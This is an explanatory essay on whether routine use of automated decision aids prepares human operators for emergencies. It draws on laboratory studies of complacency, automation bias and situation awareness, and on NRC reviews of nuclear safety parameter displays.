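# Does everyday use of an automated decision aid prepare operators for emergencies?

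## What do familiarity, situation awareness and trust mean here?

An automated decision aid detects a problem, diagnoses it or recommends a response, while a person remains responsible for the decision. Nuclear plant operators, pilots, air-defence crews, doctors and drivers work with such aids. Some use the aid every day, and others use it only when something has gone wrong. Either group can make mistakes in an emergency by following bad advice or ignoring good advice. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in their research review, *Trust in automation*. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

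Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this decision in a laboratory task. Engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a remote space capsule. When a fault occurred, a master alarm lit up, a clock started counting the seconds, and the aid displayed a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve in the oxygen supply. The student could order the repair at once or first compare the diagnosis with the tank levels, flow readings and history graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds, and confirming a diagnosis usually took two to four readings. Meanwhile, the student also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and answer checks of the communication link. A repair took 60 seconds, and if it was the wrong one, the alarm stayed red and the fault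 remained. Students who had the aid typically ordered a repair 20 to 30 seconds after the alarm.

Would an operator who uses the aid every day decide better in the seconds after an alarm than one who uses it only in emergencies? Deciding better means following the aid when its diagnosis is right and overruling it when the diagnosis is wrong. Routine use means working with the aid in normal operations, so that the operator already knows it when an emergency begins. Crisis-only use means using the aid only in emergencies, with or without earlier training on it.

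### Four kinds of familiarity

An operator can be familiar with an aid in at least four ways. System experience is the time spent working with that particular aid. Failure experience is having personally seen the aid give wrong advice or miss a problem. A good mental model is an understanding of what the aid does, what it relies on and where it fails. Domain expertise is skill in the underlying job, such as flying or reading scans, which the operator would have even without the aid.

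An operator can use an aid regularly for a year without experiencing a failure. Suppose an aid gives one wrong diagnosis in every thousand, with the errors falling at random. An operator who receives five diagnoses a shift over a year of 200 shifts will receive 1,000, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. More than a third of such operators would therefore have no experience of failure after a year. A trainee whose instructor makes the aid fail twice in one afternoon has more than they do. Some of the remaining operators may have none either, because they followed the wrong diagnosis and nobody traced the consequences back to it.

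An operator can also use an aid for many hours without learning how it works. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information about an aid: its performance (what it does, and how reliably), its process (how it does it) and its purpose (what the designers built it for). Daily use supplies plenty of information about performance. But suppose the life-support aid based its diagnosis on a single flow sensor. An operator who had learned this from the manual would doubt the diagnosis whenever that sensor looked suspect, while one who had seen a thousand correct diagnoses but didn't know about the sensor would have no reason to. People do infer process from performance, as Lee and See point out, but many different mechanisms could produce the same long run of correct diagnoses.

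Researchers have not always distinguished these kinds of familiarity, and their terms add to the confusion. Manzey and colleagues use "system experience" for whether an operator has seen the aid fail, which is failure experience under the definitions above. Lee and See cite a 1996 comparison by Riley, in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Lee and See treat this as a cultural difference between groups of workers, but it could equally come from the pilots' hours with automation or from their skill in flying, and comparing pilots with students cannot separate the two.

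Mixing these explanations is misleading because each calls for a different remedy. If hours of use help, an employer should put the aid into daily work. If experience of failures helps, drills with deliberate errors may do as well at far less cost, and if knowledge of the mechanism helps, a better manual might be enough. Mixing them can also hide an effect. Suppose long trouble-free use makes operators check less and seeing a failure makes them check more. A group that includes both kinds of veteran may then check about as often, on average, as a group of beginners, and a researcher who recorded only years of service would conclude that experience makes no difference.

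### What the aid does, and how much of it

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four stages, in the order a person would work through the same problem. In information acquisition, the system gathers readings and highlights the relevant ones. In information analysis, it combines them into an assessment, such as "leaking oxygen valve". Decision selection is choosing a response, and action implementation is carrying it out. The system may do anywhere from a little to nearly all of the work at each stage.

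Degree of automation is how much of the work a system does, from gathering information to carrying out actions. It rises when the system does more within a stage or takes on a later one. An alarm that names the fault has a higher degree of automation than a master alarm that only lights up, and a system that also advises what to do has a higher degree still. Manzey and colleagues built three versions of their life-support aid with increasing degrees of automation. The first displayed only a diagnosis. The second added a list of the necessary actions, which the operator carried out by hand. The third performed those actions itself once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. Degrees of automation can be ranked but have no unit of measurement, so we cannot use them to decide whether a very thorough diagnostic system is more automated than one that makes a crude recommendation.

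The stage matters when comparing routine and crisis-only users because it determines what users can become familiar with. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane and left the pilot to choose a response. The other also recommended a response. After years of use, a pilot with the diagnostic aid will have practised choosing a response every time, while a pilot with the recommending aid may have practised mainly agreeing.

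### Situation awareness

To overrule an aid for good reasons, an operator has to know something about the situation that does not come from the aid. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. In the capsule, an operator at level 1 notices that the oxygen reading is falling. At level 2, the operator understands that a valve is leaking and that the sensor is sound. At level 3, the operator foresees that oxygen will leave its target range before a repair ordered now can finish. An aid's diagnosis supplies a level 2 conclusion, but an operator who accepts it without opening the readings lacks the level 1 perceptions that would expose a mistake in it.

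Endsley measures situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which she describes in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), a volume of conference papers. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment and blanks the displays. The operators then answer questions about the situation at that moment, covering all three levels, and guess where they are unsure. The experimenter compares their answers with the simulator's record, or with the judgement of an expert who had all the information. An answer is correct if it falls within a set tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour of the true ground speed, and a blank answer is wrong. Endsley recommends drawing the questions at random from everything the operator needs to know, because people who can predict the questions shift their attention towards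 the answers.

Stopping the action might change how people perform. To test this, Endsley had six former military fighter pilots fly 90 simulated air battles. In a third of the battles, the pilots knew there would be no stop. In the rest, they knew there might be one, and half of those battles were stopped. Neither the stops nor the expectation of them had a significant effect on how many enemy aircraft the pilots shot down or on their own losses, but a study of six pilots could easily miss a modest effect.

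Charles Billings raised a more basic objection in the same volume. He argued that situation awareness is an abstraction that nobody can measure, and that using it to explain an error is circular. It is circular when an investigator infers poor awareness from an accident and then blames the accident on poor awareness. SAGAT partly avoids this problem because its score is based on the operator's answers to questions and does not depend on whether the operator later made a mistake. Billings did accept that researchers can assess what an operator knows about the relevant features of a situation.

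Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø reported a version for nuclear control rooms in the same volume. It covers 35 quantities, such as the water level in the pressuriser (the vessel that controls pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit). For each one, the experimenters can ask how it has recently changed, how it compares with normal and how it will develop over the next few minutes, giving 105 possible questions. At each freeze, the operators turn away from the displays and answer 12 of them. Reporting a real drift counts as a hit, overlooking one as a miss, and reporting one that did not happen as a false alarm. An operator who always reported a drift would never miss one, so the scoring measures the ability to tell drift from stability separately from the readiness to report drift. In small trials, scores fell just after a disturbance began. A licensed crew also outscored unlicensed test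 subjects, so job skill affects the score. If routine users of an aid scored higher than crisis-only users, a researcher would still have to show that the two groups were equally good at the job.

### Trust, reliance and error

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as sending the repair order that the aid's diagnosis implies. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often do not allow it, as when an operator trusts an aid but has no time to engage it. *Trust Us*, a conference paper on trust in AI, adds perceived risk to the sequence, so that people weigh their trust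 against the risk they see when forming an intention to rely or not. An operator could therefore trust an aid as much in an emergency as on a quiet day, but act differently.

A questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of people's decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with advice from AI and concluded that measuring trust does not establish whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. People may rate a system highly because its advice tends to match their own views, or distrust a system they have to use anyway. Counting how often people follow the advice is not enough either, because a person who always follows a system that is usually right will appear to use it well until it errs.

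Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the aid is in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also ask how finely trust follows changes in capability, both between the aid's functions and from moment to moment. In an emergency, whether trust adjusts from moment to moment can decide the outcome. Suppose an aid is right 99 per cent of the time on ordinary days but only 70 per cent of the time during a major fault, because the fault has damaged some of its sensors. An operator who always trusts it at the 99 per cent level is well calibrated on ordinary days but overtrusts it during the fault.

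Relying too heavily on an aid leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following the aid's advice when it is wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, though Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, use the term for a failure to act on an accurate signal. Raees and Papangelis call the opposite mistake, rejecting advice that is right, under-reliance.

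Complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant. Merritt and colleagues find that in most definitions, a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs badly as a result. But if complacency requires bad performance, a careless operator whose aid happened to be right was not complacent. It makes better sense to compare the operator's checking with the amount the risk called for, regardless of the outcome. Merritt and colleagues also stress that complacency is largely a matter of attention. People with several tasks shift their attention from the automated one to those they must do by hand, sometimes even when they do not trust the machine much. With a very reliable aid this can be a sensible use of limited attention, so how much checking is enough is debatable.

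Automation bias means giving the aid's output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) links it to wrong advice, and links complacency to missing advice. This division is useful but not strict. An operator who follows a wrong diagnosis and sends the repair order without opening any readings makes a commission error by failing to check, which is essentially complacency. Manzey and colleagues distinguish this operator from one who checks, sees that the readings contradict the diagnosis and follows it anyway, and from one who opens the right readings but does not take in what they show. All three make the same outward error, but more checking would have prevented only the first operator's.

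### The comparison that would answer the question

To answer the question directly, researchers would take people of equal domain expertise, give them the same initial training on the aid, and randomly assign them to months of daily work with it or to the same job without it. Both groups would then face two emergencies with the aid, one in which it is right and one in which it is wrong because it gives a false diagnosis or none. The order of the emergencies would have to vary from person to person, because each person can experience the aid's first failure only once. A third group with no aid at any point would show how hard each emergency is without one.

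Suppose that 100 people from each group faced each emergency, with these invented results:

| Correct decisions out of 100 | The aid is right (correct: follow it) | The aid is wrong (correct: overrule it) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine users | 95 | 40 |
| Crisis-only users | 70 | 75 |

A researcher who tested only emergencies in which the aid was right would find that routine use raises correct decisions by 25 percentage points, while one who tested only emergencies in which it was wrong would find that routine use lowers them by 35. Both findings would be correct, but neither would be enough to determine whether operators who use the aid routinely are better prepared for emergencies than those who don't.

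Which group decides better depends on how often the aid is right in emergencies. If it is right in a proportion p of them, routine users decide correctly at a rate of 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p), and crisis-only users at a rate of 0.70p + 0.75(1 − p). The two rates are equal when p is about 0.58. If the aid is right in 90 per cent of emergencies, routine users decide correctly 89.5 per cent of the time and crisis-only users 70.5 per cent.

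Crisis-only users make far more mistakes in total than routine users, but they can still do better if following a wrong diagnosis is much more harmful than rejecting a right one. Rejecting a right diagnosis may cause a minute's delay, while following a wrong one may destroy the plant. If following wrong advice (a commission error) is k times as harmful as rejecting good advice, and the aid is still right in 90 per cent of emergencies, the average loss is 0.045 + 0.06k for routine users and 0.27 + 0.025k for crisis-only users. Crisis-only users therefore do better once k exceeds about 6.4.

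Most studies cover only part of this table. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and many of the tasks came from education, business or leisure, so they offer little evidence about people who have worked with an aid for years and then face an emergency. The students in the life-support experiment had used their aid for about two hours when it first gave a wrong diagnosis, far less time than an operator would spend with one in a year. Operators in real control rooms and cockpits can have years of experience, but nobody can arrange for an aid to be wrong in a real emergency. Any answer therefore has to combine studies that each cover one or two cells, and the table shows what each study can contribute.

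## Why might regular use help an operator, and why might it harm?

An operator who uses an aid every day keeps learning about it, and much of that knowledge should be useful in an emergency. Daily use also gives them reasons to check the aid less. Both effects can grow together in one person, so routine users could do better than crisis-only users when the aid is right and worse when it is wrong, as in the invented results above.

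### How use could help

Regular use can give an operator a more detailed mental model of the aid. After several hundred diagnoses, a user of the life-support aid might notice that it identifies leaks reliably but often misdiagnoses a blocked valve as a faulty sensor. The manual may not mention this weakness if its writers didn't know about it. The operator can then trust the aid's leak diagnoses but suspect a blocked valve when it reports a faulty sensor. To learn this from use, however, the operator has to encounter both kinds of fault and find out afterwards which diagnoses were right.

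Regular users also learn where to look, so a person who has confirmed many leaks will go straight to the readings that matter. They need less effort to use the display, too. Suppose a practised user takes four seconds to open and take in a reading, and a newcomer takes eight. Three readings would take the practised user 12 seconds and the newcomer 24. Students in the life-support experiment typically took about 24 seconds to order a repair.

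Regular users know what normal output looks like. A diagnosis that appears unusually late, or names a part that has never failed before, will strike them as odd. This helps only when wrong output looks unusual. An aid that receives bad data from a faulty sensor may display a wrong diagnosis at the usual speed and in the usual format, and regular users may find it more convincing because it looks familiar.

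How much an operator gains from regular use depends on what they do while using the aid. Someone who accepts 1,000 diagnoses without opening the readings behind them learns what the display usually looks like but gets no practice in checking the diagnoses.

### How use could harm

When an operator skips a check and the aid's diagnosis is right, the operator saves effort and sees no harm. Repeated successes like this can gradually make operators less cautious, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". It can happen even to diligent, well-informed operators because most of the successes are real, although an error that nobody traces also looks like a success.

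Operators also shift their attention from a reliable aid to tasks they do by hand, because neglecting those tasks usually has noticeable effects sooner than failing to check the aid. An emergency can add many manual tasks just when the aid most needs checking.

The third route to harm is the out-of-the-loop problem. A person controlling a process by hand reads its state, chooses an action, carries it out and sees the result. When automation handles part of this loop, the person mostly watches and is poorly prepared to take over if the automation fails.

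Endsley and Kiris demonstrated the problem in 1995 with a simulated car-navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision, helped participants choose a route. The researchers compared five levels of control: participants worked without help, received recommendations, approved the system's choice before it took effect, could veto it, or left everything to the system. The system then failed, and participants had to choose for themselves. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand, and had lower situation awareness. They had noticed the basic data (level 1 of situation awareness) but understood less of what it meant (level 2). Participants who had stayed partly involved lost less awareness.

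Participants had no second task, so a shift of attention to other work cannot explain this result. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing. Similarly, in memory experiments, people remember material they produced themselves better than material they only read. Automation can also change the feedback an operator receives and, over time, erode professional skill.

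This experiment took hours, so the harm does not require years of use. It also suggests an advantage for operators who use the aid only in a crisis, because they run the process themselves until the alarm and should know its current state. They could still lose track of it if they leave most of the work to the aid during a long emergency.

More automation does not always reduce understanding. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested a range of automation levels in another simulated control task. When the computer carried out the actions, performance improved during normal operation, but people recovered less well after a failure. When the computer chose between options, people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, perhaps because they had more time to take in the situation.

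People who are out of the loop may also not realise it. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a driving experiment at Macquarie University in Australia. Drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and they recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually.

### Two feedback loops

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined complacency and automation bias in a single model. It starts with three influences on how an operator divides attention: the aid, including how reliable it is and how much it does; the operator's attitude to technology, confidence and tiredness; and the situation, such as how many other tasks there are and whether the operator will have to answer for the result.

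When an aid is reliable and the workload is heavy, operators tend to shift their attention away from the underlying readings. They may not open the readings, or may open them but give them too little weight. Either way, they lose some situation awareness. The outcome then depends on whether the aid is right.

If the aid is right, the loss of awareness does no visible damage. The repair works, the alarm clears, and the operator has one more reason to think that checking was unnecessary. Each time the aid is right, they become more willing to skip the next check, which is the learned carelessness described above.

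If the aid is wrong, the operator may make a commission or omission error. Only after someone discovers the error does the operator trust the aid less and check more, which counteracts the tendency to check less when the aid is right. With an aid that gives one wrong diagnosis in 1,000, an operator gets about 999 experiences that encourage less checking for each one that could encourage more.

The model therefore predicts that system experience and failure experience will have opposite effects on how much an operator checks, and researchers have tested this prediction in the laboratory. The model does not give numbers, so we cannot use it to predict how many successes would offset the effect of one failure.

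### When checking stops paying

An invented example, not a finding about real operators, can show how this might work. Let c be the time and effort a check takes, and L the harm from an undetected error, measured on the same scale. Suppose a check always reveals an error if there is one. If the aid is wrong with probability p, skipping the check causes an average harm of pL, so checking is worthwhile as long as p is greater than c/L.

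The operator doesn't know p and has to estimate it from experience. One standard method, Laplace's rule of succession, is to use

(failures + 1) / (cases + 2).

With no experience at all, the estimate is 1/2. Each success lowers it, and each failure raises it.

Suppose an undetected error is 50 times as bad as having to do a check, so that c/L = 1/50. After 48 cases without a failure, an operator's estimate of the failure rate is 1/50, and checking is no longer worthwhile. An operator who has seen one failure reaches that point only after 98 cases, because 2/100 is also 1/50. At five diagnoses a shift, the first operator would stop checking after about 10 shifts and the second after about 20. Each further failure would add 50 cases.

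These operators are behaving reasonably on the evidence they have, but some will stop checking too soon. Suppose the aid is wrong once in 30 cases, often enough to make checking worthwhile. The chance of seeing no failure in the first 48 cases is (29/30)^48, or about 20 per cent. About one operator in five would therefore stop checking an aid they ought to check. They would also be less likely to discover their mistake, because they would miss errors that a check would have revealed.

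But practice can also give an operator reason to keep checking for longer, by making each check easier. If regular use halves the effort a check takes, c/L falls to 1/100, and an operator who has seen no failures should keep checking for 98 cases instead of 48. An employer could get the same benefit by redesigning the display to make the relevant readings easier to find.

### An accurate estimate for the wrong conditions

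Suppose the aid is wrong in one of every 1,000 routine cases but in one of every 10 emergencies. A routine user who has seen one failure in 1,000 cases estimates the error rate at 2/1,002, or about 0.2 per cent. That is close to the true rate for routine work and far below the 2 per cent at which checking becomes worthwhile. In an emergency, where the true rate is 10 per cent, skipping the check saves c but loses an average of L/10, which is 5c.

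Including emergencies in the tally would hardly help. If one case in 200 is an emergency, the aid's overall error rate is still only about 0.15 per cent. Operators would have to count emergencies separately, and few would see enough of them for a good estimate. Operators would also have to recognise an emergency early, which is hard if it begins with an ordinary-looking alarm.

An operator who uses the aid only in crises, and has no experience with it yet, starts by estimating that it is wrong half the time. This estimate is five times too high, but it leads the operator to check the advice, which is the right action. If there were no time to check, the same estimate could be harmful, because the operator might reject the aid's advice even though it is right in nine emergencies out of 10.

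An emergency can also increase the burden of checking. If time pressure makes that burden five times as great while L stays the same, checking is worthwhile only when the aid is wrong more than one time in 10. Routine users who can check quickly then have an advantage, if they realise they need to check.

### Do people do worse when automation fails?

The best-known attempt to measure the trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues. They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if results always rise with the degree of automation and −1 if they always fall.

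| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, operators generally performed better in normal running but worse after a breakdown. Their workload also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, calls this trade-off in performance the lumberjack effect.

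The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared aids for understanding a situation with aids that also helped choose an action. The correlation was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the greatest danger comes when people stop choosing actions for themselves. However, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's own research group, so the −0.90 is weak support for a general rule.

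These correlations describe the direction and consistency of an effect but not its size, so they cannot show whether the gains in normal operation outweigh the losses at failure. The "breakdown" was also a complete loss of the automation, after which participants had to do the task by hand, which is different from an aid that keeps working but gives wrong advice. Onnasch and colleagues counted errors caused by wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness, the kind of inference that Billings criticised as circular.

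Having more automation is also different from having more experience with it. None of the 18 experiments compared people who had used an aid for months with people who had not, and none included training with deliberate failures. They support the out-of-the-loop explanation more directly than the explanation that operators learn to be careless over years of work.

### Does the pattern hold for professionals?

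The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), examined the other four and found little sign of the trade-off. In one, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. In another, air traffic controllers showed no significant effect on any measure. The study of airline pilots had a result only for normal operation, where more automation helped. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the pattern might apply to simple laboratory tasks but not to complex work. Four studies are too few to establish this, especially as one had only six participants and the method counted any non-significant difference as no effect.

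*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator. Eight crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, using a computerised procedure that did varying amounts of the work. During the test, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse, and their situation awareness scores were higher.

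Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied with five objections. The most important was that the valve had failed while the computerised procedure kept working. A working aid may well help a crew with a plant fault, whatever the aid's degree of automation. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about emergencies in which the aid is right, but very little about those in which it is wrong.

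The experiment's measure of situation awareness was also weak. Crews rated how important various plant readings were, but as Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance, and the experiment didn't measure routine performance for comparison with performance during the fault. The missing comparison matters for testing the whole trade-off, but less for deciding whether automation made crews worse at handling a fault. Wickens and colleagues accepted that nobody had yet settled how far the effect applies to complex real work.

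Part of the dispute is about what counts as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined the term poorly. They used three aviation incidents to show that a narrow definition leaves out important cases. An aid may shut down, work correctly from bad sensor data, or do what its designers intended in a situation they did not foresee. A shutdown may be obvious, but bad data can produce a plausible wrong diagnosis, so experience with one may not prepare an operator well for the other.

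Researchers still disagree about how widely the trade-off applies. Johnson (2025), a paper on automation that adapts to its users, treats it as clearly established. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) leaves open whether the classic effects also occur with generative AI, because the original studies used trained operators in limited domains. Many of those operators were students with a few hours' practice, so "trained" overstates their preparation.

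In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave participants two aids in simulated air traffic control. One highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and the other had a higher degree of automation. Participants were worse at detecting a failure of the more automated aid when the highlighting also failed, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. In a real emergency, one damaged sensor could mislead two aids at once, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

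## Do operators turn to an emergency aid they seldom use?

An aid can help in an emergency only if someone consults it. In the life-support experiment, the diagnosis appeared on the student's screen automatically, but many real aids require a person to go to a terminal, log in and find the right page, which someone under pressure may not do. Operators who reserve the aid for emergencies and then don't consult it miss its correct advice, though they also avoid its errors.

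### An emergency planner's maxim

Murray Turoff (2002) wrote in *Past and Future Emergency Response Information Systems* that an emergency system people have not used regularly beforehand "will never be of use in an actual emergency". He attributed this view to the Office of Emergency Preparedness, an agency under the US President that closed in 1973. The agency could take command of all federal resources, including the military, once a federal emergency had been declared. Turoff described the maxim as part of the agency's "lore and wisdom", which came partly from staff who had served in the Second World War. The maxim is based on practitioners' experience, and he gave no experiment or count of failed systems to support it.

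Other items on Turoff's list suggest why the maxim might be true. People in emergencies work 14 to 18 hours a day and have no patience for anything unrelated to the crisis, which would include learning a new program. Nobody can predict who will be doing which job, so the person at the terminal may not be the one who took the course. In *The Design of a Dynamic Emergency Response Management Information System (DERMIS)*, Turoff, Chumer and colleagues (2004) later drew nine premises from the use of an earlier system, EMISARI, so the premises rest on the same sort of evidence as the maxim. They added five concepts from published research and derived eight general design principles.

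EMISARI's own history suggests that the maxim is too strong. In 1970 the Office of Emergency Preparedness tried out a program for collecting expert opinion over a computer network, with groups of 20 to 30 people. A year later, when the agency had to administer a national freeze on wages and prices, it converted the program into EMISARI in one week. The system came to serve 200 to 300 people around the country, most of whom can hardly have used it regularly before the freeze. They used it to exchange data and messages. Because it contained nothing specific to wages or prices, the government could use it again for strikes, fuel shortages and natural disasters.

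People can evidently learn a new system during a crisis if they have days to do so, but a reactor operator may have only minutes. Turoff's remedy was to use the emergency system in everyday work, for reporting anything out of the ordinary. Most organisations have small crises all the time, such as delays and cost overruns, and he thought these could serve as practice.

### The safety display after Three Mile Island

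American nuclear plants tried something similar on a large scale. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The control room's instruments were widely scattered and showed the state of individual components. According to *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems* (Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues, 1989), this made it hard for the crew to form an overall picture, and encouraged operators to fixate on a few readings and pursue irrelevant faults while the reactor was in danger.

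The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with the Safety Parameter Display System, a screen that brings the most important readings together. *A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept*, an early paper from the NRC, describes it as a detection aid. The NRC's *Functional Criteria for Emergency Response Facilities* (1981) set out five things it should cover:

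- control of the nuclear reaction
- cooling of the reactor core
- the soundness of the cooling system
- control of radioactivity
- the condition of the containment building.

For each of these, the display shows a few key measurements, such as coolant pressure, and how they have been changing. The crew still has to choose a response, and the NRC expected operators to check the display against many other instruments. *Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)* (1984), an NRC guide for its reviewers, did not include help with diagnosis in the display's principal function. The 1981 document was guidance, but the NRC later required the display through orders and licence conditions for individual plants.

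The NRC wanted the display to run in normal operation as well as in emergencies. Its primary function was to help operators notice quickly that something was going wrong, which it could not do if they switched it on only after an alarm. Running it continuously would also make it familiar, at least to the control room crew, who would see it on every shift.

The NRC also wanted copies of the display in a technical support centre close to the control room and an emergency operations facility near the site. Plants had to activate these facilities only when an emergency reached a certain severity. Some people would therefore use the system routinely, while others might use it only in emergencies and exercises.

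### What the reviewers found

Lapinsky and colleagues, who worked for the NRC, reported on reviews of the display at 57 reactor units between 1984 and 1987. Every unit had a system designed to run in both normal and emergency conditions, but most of these systems fell short in other ways.

| Requirement | Units that met it, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Designed for normal and emergency conditions | 57 |
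| Enough measurements to cover the five safety functions | 25 |
| Continuous display of safety status | 21 |
| Adequate procedures and training | 21 |
| Adequate reliability | 12 |

About 30 per cent of the systems locked up frequently. One common trigger was heavy use of several terminals at once, which happens after a reactor trip (an emergency shutdown). A system could therefore be more likely to lock up in an emergency than on an ordinary day, and a crew that had found it dependable in quiet conditions would have had no warning.

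Users could also cause a lock-up themselves. Some systems did not show that they were processing a command, so casual users kept typing. Complicated commands also led to typing mistakes. Lapinsky and colleagues thought the training problem was worse where the display shared a computer with the emergency facilities, whose staff might use the system only a few times a year.

This gives some support to a modest version of Turoff's maxim, that people who rarely use a system are more likely to have trouble operating it. But the reviewers did not count errors by type of user. Rare use also coincided with poor training, and the shared computer may have been more heavily loaded, so the review cannot show how much each of these contributed to the trouble.

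Control-room staff made serious mistakes too. At one plant, even with the display in the control room, one of its main users thought a certain colour meant there was too little valid data to judge a safety function, when it meant the function was in jeopardy. In an emergency, this person might have mistaken the display's most urgent message for a sensor fault.

At plants where the display was reliable, operators generally used it every day, and those the reviewers interviewed considered it at least as reliable as any other instrument. At other plants, operators learned to mistrust it, and several plants instructed them not to use it. The display's reliability could explain both the use and the trust, so this pattern does not establish that daily use makes people comfortable with an aid. The plants with reliable systems had also trained their operators before putting the display into service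 and had tested it with them in simulated emergencies.

The same problem affects Turoff's maxim. Suppose an agency has ten emergency systems, and five are slow and full of errors. Staff avoid those five in daily work and avoid them again in a crisis. An observer would find that the neglected systems were useless in the emergency, as the maxim predicts, but requiring staff to use them every day would not have made them faster or corrected their errors.

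### Learning the wrong lesson from daily exposure

Two of the faults that Lapinsky and colleagues describe show how seeing an aid every day can worsen an operator's mental model of it.

Some displays had an alarm for a reactor failing to shut down when it should, one of the most serious events in a nuclear plant. The programmers had not connected this alarm to the system that orders a shutdown, so it was on whenever the reactor was running above about 3 to 5 per cent of full power. Operators therefore saw a false alarm throughout normal operation.

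The alarm would have worked after a trip. If the shutdown succeeded, power would fall and the alarm would presumably clear. If the shutdown failed, power would stay high and the alarm would stay on, looking just as it did on every ordinary day. Lapinsky and colleagues warned that operators might ignore it because they had grown used to it. Someone who first saw the display after the trip would have had less reason to dismiss the alarm.

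At another plant, the display could not raise any of its top-level safety alarms until after a trip. The operators did not know this. They had never seen one of these alarms while the reactor was producing power, so they concluded that the system was very reliable.

If an alarm is able to sound, a long silence during safe operation shows that it rarely goes off without cause, but not whether it would sound in real trouble, because there has been no trouble to detect. At this plant, no alarm of any kind could sound before a trip, so silence did not even show that false alarms were rare.

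Under the rule of succession from the previous section, an operator who counts 200 quiet shifts as 200 successes will estimate the chance that the display misses a problem at 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent. But there was no problem to detect on any of those shifts, so the number of relevant cases is zero and the estimate should still be 1/2.

Operators who had learned to ignore the permanent alarm could reject a correct warning, while those who trusted the silent display could commit an omission error if a problem developed before the trip. In both cases, everyday work gave operators plenty of experience with the display, but none under conditions in which its output was informative.

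Better engineering or better information could have prevented both habits, which more exposure would have strengthened. Most plants used additional signals, such as whether the shutdown breakers had opened, to tell normal running from a failed shutdown. Operators would have learned from a sentence in the manual that the top-level alarms could not sound before a trip. The reviewers did not observe either crew handling a real emergency, so the harm remains a prediction, but the operators at the second plant were plainly wrong about their display.

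Lapinsky and colleagues found a less obvious problem with how often systems collected data. A system might redraw a reading every few seconds but take a new measurement only once a minute, so the reading would look steady between measurements even if the true value was climbing. At some plants, staff could change the measuring rate without telling the operators, who generally assumed that every redraw showed new data. Most readings hardly changed in normal operation, so the assumption did no harm and operators had little chance to discover the mistake in daily use.

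### Training with and without the display

The NRC required plants to train operators to respond to accidents both with and without the display. Its staff worried that operators would come to rely on the display too much because it was convenient. The staff also held that operators should never act on the display alone. The systems also froze so often that crews needed to be able to manage without them.

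The 21 units that met the requirement for procedures and training wrote emergency procedures that included checks of the safety functions, taught operators to use the display, had them practise handling accidents with and without it, and kept a user's manual in the control room.

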